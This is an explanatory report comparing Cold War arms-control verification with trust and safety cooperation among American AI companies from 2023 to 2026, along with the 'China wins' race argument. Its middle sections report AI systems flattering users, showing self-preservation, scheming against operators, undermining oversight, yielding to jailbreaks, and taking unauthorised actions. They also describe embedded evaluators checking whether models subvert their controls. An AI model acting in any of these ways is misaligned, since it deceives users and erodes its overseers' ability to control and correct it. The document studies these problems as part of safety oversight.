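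In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 men and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with assault-landing and river-crossing units. The Soviet cut of 1956 had been more than twice as large, but the army could quickly recall those men. The 1988 cuts were harder to fake because they included the tanks and bridging equipment the Soviets would have needed to invade Western Europe. A defensive government could give these up much more easily than one planning to attack. The withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe persuaded American leaders for the same reason.

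Offensive realists doubt that any signal is safe to rely on. As Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe their position, states must assume the worst about one another and so end up in conflict even when both sides mean well. Gorbachev is a partial counterexample, but his successors did not share all his aims, and other states can learn little from a leader's signals about whoever holds power next.

AI companies have few assets that, like a tank division, are slow to return once withdrawn. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so a company that takes chips off training can put them back within days. Letting outsiders inspect the company is a better signal, because inspection does more harm to a company with something to hide than to an honest one. Amodei's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee is such a signal, provided that the evaluators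 can report what they find.

### What inspectors did under the INF Treaty

Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, liked to quote a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The INF Treaty he signed in 1987 required little trust, because each government gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors visited the sites to check the lists. Inspectors also watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles.

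The treaty then allowed each side 185 short-notice inspections over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors gave at least 16 hours' notice of their arrival but named the site only after they had entered the country. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one of the other's missile plants, with the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah.

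These inspections required an inspector to determine only whether a building contained a missile, not whether Gorbachev was sincere. The total ban made this easier because a single missile proved a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles, an inspector who found one would have learned almost nothing about whether the limit had been exceeded.

The hardest case was telling apart the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the two were identical from the outside but differed in their warheads. The SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 one, so inspectors identified each missile by measuring the pattern of neutrons coming from it while it was closed.

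The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled in the treaty. According to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned missile in the late 2000s. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after that violation (American Academy of Arts and Sciences, 2024). The timing suggests that the inspections had been useful, though Russia's relations with the West had also worsened.

### What inspections give away

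Governments refuse inspectors for honest reasons as well as dishonest ones. Khrushchev refused them because he was hiding weakness rather than a plan to break the treaty. His complaint that Western scientists wanted inspections in order to bring in spies could sound like a cheat's excuse, but he wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

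The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals things that would help an enemy. Agreements are most likely when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from permitted ones, and when it is separate from the rest of the economy and armed forces. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this explanation to AI, which meets neither condition well, and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

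Companies also fear that inspections will expose their trade secrets. American drug manufacturers lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI developers have even more to lose. An inspector who saw an SS-20 missile could not leave with it, but someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the whole product.

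Engineers are trying to design checks that reveal only whether a party is complying. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting devices on every cable entering or leaving a data centre. The devices would record a hash, a short code computed from the data. An auditor could later ask for a sample of the data, have a secure facility check it, and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The design is meant for parties who suspect each other of tampering, so it does not need a processor that both sides trust. It is similar to measuring neutrons from a closed missile, though nobody has yet used the design to enforce an agreement.

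### What can be counted in AI

Chips are AI's nearest equivalent to missiles. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and one makes the machines needed to print the chips. A treaty body could therefore track each new chip from the factory. Existing chips would be harder to track. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that hold them for only about 15% of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

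Larger hidden data centres are easier for inspectors to find. One with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually recognise, while one with the power of 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A government that was actively hiding a site might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hiding also gets easier as better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

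An inspector who finds the chips must still learn what they are being used for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) recorded the current drawn by an Nvidia chip while it trained models, answered users and ran unrelated programs, with some of the training hidden inside supposedly ordinary use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe such sensors as one of six largely independent layers of checking. The others are security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical ones until engineers make substantial progress. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are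 more optimistic about the narrower task of checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They examine methods that governments could introduce in about a year.

Limits on AI research are even harder to verify, because the research produces nothing like the flash and fallout of an atmospheric nuclear test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on such research, including whistleblower rewards, resident auditors and surprise inspections. Members of the chemical weapons treaty already have the right to request surprise inspections, but none has ever done so.

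The parties would also need to know what to ban. The INF Treaty banned missiles by their range, which engineers could measure. An AI agreement could limit the computing power used in training, but Baker and colleagues caution that someone must still show that staying below the limit makes a model safe. Otherwise, inspectors could confirm that every company had complied even though the limit did not prevent the danger.

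Verification could already support a rule about very large, declared data centres, but it could not yet show that a rival had stopped looking for better methods. On that, a company that thinks its rival is dishonest would have to rely on the rival's word.

### Private meetings between scientists

The people who write inspection rules must understand the technology on both sides. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, two years after Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. The Pugwash conferences have continued since. Participants come as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments, and the discussions are private, so they can try out an idea without committing anyone to it.

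Participants credit the Pugwash conferences with helping to prepare the test ban. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists there proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", which would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations that December. But the idea did not settle the inspection dispute, and the treaty the governments signed did not need the boxes.

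The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. From the mid-1960s, American scientists argued to Soviet colleagues at Pugwash and related meetings that defences would push each side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders at first found it absurd to object to defence, but later accepted the limits. In his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, the historian Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts influenced Soviet policy. He thinks they mattered because a few scientists could reach the top leaders directly, and mattered less when those leaders would not listen. Working defences were also expensive and difficult to build, which favoured a treaty, so it is hard to say how much the scientists added.

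Private talk carries risks too. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately indicated that two to four inspections a year would be enough, and he felt cheated when the United States kept asking for more. Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to attend the Pugwash conferences, which a US Senate subcommittee accused of serving Soviet propaganda.

AI researchers have the shared expertise that such a channel requires. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research, and many of them read the same papers. Chinese and Western scientists already meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and in Beijing in 2024 they proposed red lines, including one against AI systems copying themselves without human approval. But much of the most important knowledge is inside companies, whose scientists own shares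 and must keep their employers' secrets. University scientists can speak more freely, but they may not know what the latest models can do.

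## Safety cooperation among American AI companies from 2023 to 2026

American AI companies also distrust one another, but they have cooperated on safety without a treaty or inspectors with a legal right of entry. Between 2023 and 2026 they agreed to share information about dangers, tested each other's models, planned a common standards body and endorsed a slowdown, sometimes within months of their worst quarrels. Work on standards recovered best from those quarrels. The slowdown made the least progress, and by early December 2026 it consisted of a few steps that individual companies had taken separately.

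### The Frontier Model Forum

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Its first executive director, Chris Meserole, became responsible for advancing safety research, sharing knowledge with academics and policymakers, and developing best practices, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Chris Meserole Named Frontier Model Forum Executive Director*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, but Musk's xAI did not.

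In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members have a selfish reason to report flaws and attacks. Someone who finds a trick that works on one company's model will often try it on the others, so a company that sends a warning may later receive a useful one. Reporting a dangerous capability is more awkward, because a competitor can learn from the report how far ahead the sender is.

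By November 2023 Amodei had called Altman and OpenAI evil in internal messages, but this did not stop his company from signing the agreement. The agreement's effect is harder to judge because the members do not publish what they send each other, and a company can promise to share warnings and then send very few.

### Testing a rival's models

In the early summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, self-preservation and attempts to undermine oversight. OpenAI tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 put their developer's instructions above a user's, resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting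 round safeguards), made up facts, or schemed against the people running them.

Some of the findings favored the competitor. Anthropic judged that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which helped more readily with harmful requests, and it found that every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test for made-up facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. The Claude models followed their developer's instructions well but were less resistant to jailbreaks than OpenAI's reasoning models. A company has no commercial reason to praise a competitor, so this praise is more believable than what either company says about itself.

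The two companies were also quarrelling over access to Claude that summer. On 1 August Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to its models. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for safety tests and comparing models. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the dispute had nothing to do with the joint tests.

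Anthropic withheld access that could help OpenAI compete, but made an exception for access that could reveal faults. Competition explains that choice better than dislike does, because dislike would have given Anthropic little reason to make the exception. However, the testing was largely over before the dispute became public, and the harshest exchange between the two companies was still six months away.

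### A standards body on the Wall Street model

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). FINRA depends on the state, because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules, and the law requires brokers who deal with the public to belong to it.

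The idea seemed to suit both the companies and the government. Within a week, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the two sides could soon agree on one.

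OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, and Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the plan to Hassabis's proposal. Altman had proposed OpenAI to Musk eleven years earlier so that someone other than Google would reach AGI first, but his company was now adopting a plan from the head of Google's laboratory. It may have helped that Hassabis had stayed out of the quarrels of early 2026, so neither Altman nor Amodei had to accept an idea from someone he had recently accused of lying.

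In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead without government oversight. They had wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The new body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The companies had not said how it would enforce any of this.

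They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and do not appear to have done so by early December. FINRA is effective because a broker that leaves it can no longer deal with the public. Without a law behind the Authority, an AI company that disliked a ruling could resign. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

On 29 September, six of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the government-hosted White House Accord on Super Intelligence, their one joint agreement that month. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord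 sets standards but does little to address the speed of AI development.

### The endorsements of 12 September

In early 2026 the companies were moving away from restraint in the AI race. In late February, during the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. Transformer published *The end of voluntary pauses* the same week. Kaplan, the Anthropic co-founder, told Time that promises to stop unilaterally made little sense while competitors were blazing ahead. His argument was about the competitors' speed and did not require him to think them wicked.

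In July both Kaplan and Amodei signed the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but it did not ask any company to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In an assurance game, common knowledge of a fact can matter more than the fact itself, because a company that privately wants a slowdown will still race if it thinks it is the only one. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours, according to Fortune (2026).

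Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and because the attack by OpenAI's agents had shown what badly aligned systems could do. He feared that a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He thought another year or two with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

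Dario Amodei's three rivals answered his essay the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk had signed the 2023 open letter but, by Berkowitz's account, had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown.

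This was a remarkable agreement among people who had attacked one another harshly earlier that year, and it went against the commercial interest of the companies that were behind. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. If everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. A rival could easily have dismissed the chief executive's essay as a trick to protect that lead, but none of the three did so in public.

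But their replies committed them to very little. Amodei defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, and said it did not mean halting progress. A company can agree with that without agreeing on how long is enough. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes included a date or an amount. The companies were also under political pressure. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress wanted to act against AI before they left Washington, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

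Kydd's logic about arms control, applied to AI companies, implies that a statement reassures a rival only if a dishonest company would be unwilling to make it. A company that meant to keep racing could have endorsed the essay just as easily. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point that evening when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

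### What the evaluators can see

The most concrete part of Amodei's plan was giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access, which Altman promised to match. According to ABC News, the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. They would judge the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

Competitors cannot tell from outside whether a company has stopped a training run, but someone with a laptop on its internal network can.

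Anthropic began on 15 October with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and publish their conclusions.

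OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower terms for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. METR will examine one training run, OpenAI's largest so far in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully.

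In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these arrangements fall short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI gives each group what it needs for an agreed study, but the group cannot look around as an employee can. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz still welcomed the agreements, because the evaluators are credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in. Apollo also obtained useful protections. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may say publicly how the removals limit its conclusions.

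Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the evaluators as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's own pledge. If that was deliberate, the joint standard gave OpenAI a way to do less than its chief executive had promised, an example of how agreeing on a common minimum can lower companies' ambitions as well as raise them.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and is the closest thing they have to a common inspector. If Anthropic trusts METR, it doesn't have to rely on Altman's word about OpenAI's training run. So far, though, METR can vouch for only part of what OpenAI does, and both companies can withhold some of what evaluators write.

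### Whether anyone slowed down

The clearest pauses came before Amodei's essay. By 21 August OpenAI had paused its largest reinforcement-learning run while it studied what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment", according to Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026). Closer monitoring was also adding about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that, after three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions, it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended some riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of that training had since resumed.

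Some people in the industry credited the July staff statement. A commentator known as Roon, whom Fortune describes as widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether it was a success story, then said he hoped companies would next time act "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events". His second remark weakens the first, because both companies stopped after something had gone wrong in their own systems, and a company might do that whatever its rivals were doing.

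On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. He had already said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing the sale is better evidence of his sincerity than his reply to Amodei, since the sale would have raised a great deal of money. However, the postponement does not slow any training.

Anthropic's most substantial step became public on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI, including a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,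 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to improve later models. This limits how quickly each model can help build the next. If a new model arrived every three months, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15% at most, and by less if researchers kept using the older model in the meantime.

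Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing stronger models. Google released Gemini 4 that autumn, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174, up from the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so this increase equalled more than four months of progress at the usual rate. At that rate, a six-week delay would amount to less than two points of progress. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched Fable 5.2 by 17 November.

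These releases do not prove that anyone broke a promise. The companies had probably done much of the work on these models before 12 September, so a slowdown in training would not show in releases until 2027. Delayed releases can also mislead, because a company whose researchers use an unreleased model to build a better one has slowed its sales more than its development. On 24 November Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been hard to control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold a model back, but that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

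Endorsement therefore led to some restraint by individual companies but not yet to joint restraint among rivals. Anthropic did not require other companies to delay in return for its own delay, and no rival is known to have matched it. By early December, companies in democratic countries had not taken Amodei's second step of jointly limiting the pace of progress.

### Law, secrets and shareholders

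Even companies that trusted each other would have trouble agreeing to slow down, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output, and a joint promise to delay new models could look like one. Making the promise for safety reasons may not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from an engineers' association, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous.

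The law restricts the other forms of cooperation less. Companies may usually report security flaws to one another and take part in open standards bodies, though a standards body would be at legal risk if its largest members used it to exclude competitors. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption to work on safety. These statements can both be true, because a company does not need permission to slow down on its own.

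Critics doubt the companies' motives. A smaller developer has reason to suspect a cartel when three of the largest companies belong to a body that writes the tests everyone must pass, because a fixed testing cost hurts a small company more than a large one. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. This suspicion does not depend on any quarrel between the companies and would probably grow if they became friendlier, since antitrust officials generally worry when competitors become too close.

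Trade secrets are another obstacle. Before agreeing to a common pace of development, a rival would want to know the details of computing power and training that Anthropic keeps private.

Financial interests create a further conflict. Heath thought that investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company when it paused its largest run. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so its managers now answer to shareholders who can sell as soon as they hear that a model is late. Its next pause will test Heath's view. Amodei disclosed the six-week delay less than two weeks after trading began, which suggests that Anthropic can withstand the pressure, at least for a delay of that size.

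Amodei hopes to use competition for safety instead. He described a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a careful practice and other companies copy it to avoid losing staff or customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done so. This criticises a rival's practices without casting the rival as a villain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay in a position to set the example, which also pushes the others to race, a tension Amodei admits.

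### Quarrels and cooperation compared

The table sets the main public quarrels beside the joint projects of the same period.

| Period | Quarrels | Cooperation and restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | Musk says OpenAI is training its AI to lie | Statement on extinction; Frontier Model Forum |
| **2024** | Musk sues OpenAI | Amazon and Meta join the Forum |
| **March–August 2025** | Anthropic researcher calls xAI's launch "reckless"; Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's general access to Claude | Information-sharing agreement; tests of each other's models |
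| **February–March 2026** | Super Bowl advertisements; Musk's attack on Anthropic; Amodei's leaked memo about OpenAI | No new joint project known; Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone |
| **July–September 2026** | No comparable public exchange known | Staff statement; training pauses; 12 September endorsements; plan for a standards body; White House Accord |
| **October–November 2026** | No comparable public exchange known | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI; Anthropic's six-week delay |

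Hostility alone does not seem to have prevented cooperation. The table shows nothing new in the angriest months and a great deal in the calmer ones, but the same companies cooperated in 2023 and 2025 while some of them were quarrelling. In 2026 the quarrels and the agreements were only months apart, and Amodei never publicly withdrew his charge that Altman lied. If a low opinion of Altman had been enough to prevent cooperation, it should still have prevented it in September.

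Events outside the feuds predict the cooperation better. Both training pauses followed incidents in the companies' own systems. The September endorsements came when Congress was threatening to act and a researcher had just publicly resigned. The standards plan lost its government supervisor because of a disagreement inside the administration. Still, six rows are too few to separate these causes, and fear may have both quieted the quarrels and encouraged the agreements. The table also leaves out private cooperation, where a feud could do harm unnoticed. For example, there would be no public record if a security engineer had decided in March not to call a colleague at the other company.

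Joint standards survived the hostility best. A plan involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took shape about half a year after the leaked memo, and OpenAI adopted the idea of outside evaluators from the man who wrote the memo. Information sharing produced the most concrete result, the tests published in 2025, but these came before the worst of the feud, and little is known about what companies have shared through the Forum since.

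Race restraint remains the weakest area of cooperation. Villain framing could be the reason, because restraint requires the most trust in a rival, but antitrust law and competition also discourage restraint more than other forms of cooperation. Anthropic could delay a model or give METR access, and OpenAI could give access to its own choice of outside evaluators, without either company thinking well of the other's leader. The two companies have not made an agreement that would require them to rely on each other.

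## The portrayal of China as the dangerous rival

If American AI companies slow down, Chinese companies might not, and China could then take the lead in a technology that may decide economic and military power. This argument, shortened to "if we slow down, China wins", has become the standard objection in Washington to slowing the AI race. Companies have also used it against safety rules.

In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that a real race would tempt developers to cut corners on safety. They warned that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing, and could start a real one. Such talk makes people feel there is no time for the slow, inclusive discussion that good rules require, and it encourages them to see other countries as opponents in a contest with one winner.

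The claim that China will win depends partly on facts, such as how close Chinese companies are and what they are trying to build. It also depends on beliefs about China's character, namely that it would never slow down in return and that its victory would be a disaster. In the race models, either belief can make racing look like the better choice.

### How the race story spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* summarises research for a forthcoming paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. It draws on advertisements, testimony to Congress and companies' submissions to government, and compares what people said about China with their contracts, investments and government jobs.

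The portrayal of China as a dangerous rival took hold after July 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators questioning him after a scandal over users' data that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts.

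The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because it feared that whichever country built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. The Trump administration also wants to beat China, but several of its advisers have doubted that AGI is near. David Sacks, then its leading AI official, said that winning meant the world would run on American technology, which was a reason to sell chips to China. Officials used the same rivalry to justify opposite policies, which suggests that they and companies often used it to support what they already wanted.

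This evidence shows who promoted the story and who gained from it. But people can gain from a belief that is sincerely held and true, and Transformer grants that some of the promoters have legitimate concerns. The article doesn't explain how the researchers chose their examples, and anyone who looks for companies invoking China will find them. Ó hÉigeartaigh had been criticising race rhetoric for years, so the article is not an independent test of his earlier warning. In the article's favour, two of the organisations it names as having shaped Biden's policy share Transformer's main funder.

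### Why safety rules came to look like surrender

People usually judge a safety rule by whether it prevents more harm than it causes, but those who think a Chinese lead would be catastrophic may oppose even a good rule if it takes up American companies' time. They may also see the rule's supporters as helping the enemy.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that each month gained by moving faster does more for national security than any oversight could. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. A month later, OpenAI wrote to the White House about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Transformer, OpenAI invoked China in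 support of every proposal in that document, including one for looser copyright limits on training data.

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, argued on a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Americans who talk to Chinese experts have also drawn suspicion. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

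The pacing proposals of September 2026 met the same objection. Four days before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as the Center for American Progress reports. On the day of the essay, according to Berkowitz, Sacks and others in Silicon Valley argued that slowing down would only let adversaries without such scruples catch up. Yet that evening Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. He would hardly have done so if he had expected China to win as a result, so he probably expected them to refuse. Leavy (2026) put the objection in his title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

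Abiri replies that deregulation does not provide the security its supporters promise, because AI spreads so quickly that a lead gained by skipping safeguards soon disappears. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. But the shrinking gap also supports the case for deregulation, since even a short American delay could put Chinese companies ahead if they are so close.

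The China argument has not always succeeded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of the risks of their use. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws, although the ban's supporters had said America needed it to beat China. The argument also failed to persuade most voters in the Change Research poll, so it may work better for lobbying than for winning over the public.

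### The case for fearing a Chinese lead

The portrayal of China as a dangerous rival may be accurate even if it suits lobbyists. The Chinese Communist Party allows no rival party, censors the press and the internet, and can require companies to help its intelligence services. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, harshly criticizes Amodei's position but accepts that China has misused AI, citing reports that the party uses AI to tighten censorship and that local police have gained access to "predictive policing" technology.

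Powerful AI could make an authoritarian government much harder to remove. Dictators depend on soldiers, police and informers who might refuse an order, and AI could do much of their work. Anthropic gives this as its reason for focusing on the Chinese Communist Party, which it considers the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. China also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so its neighbours have reason to worry about a Chinese army equipped with the world's best AI.

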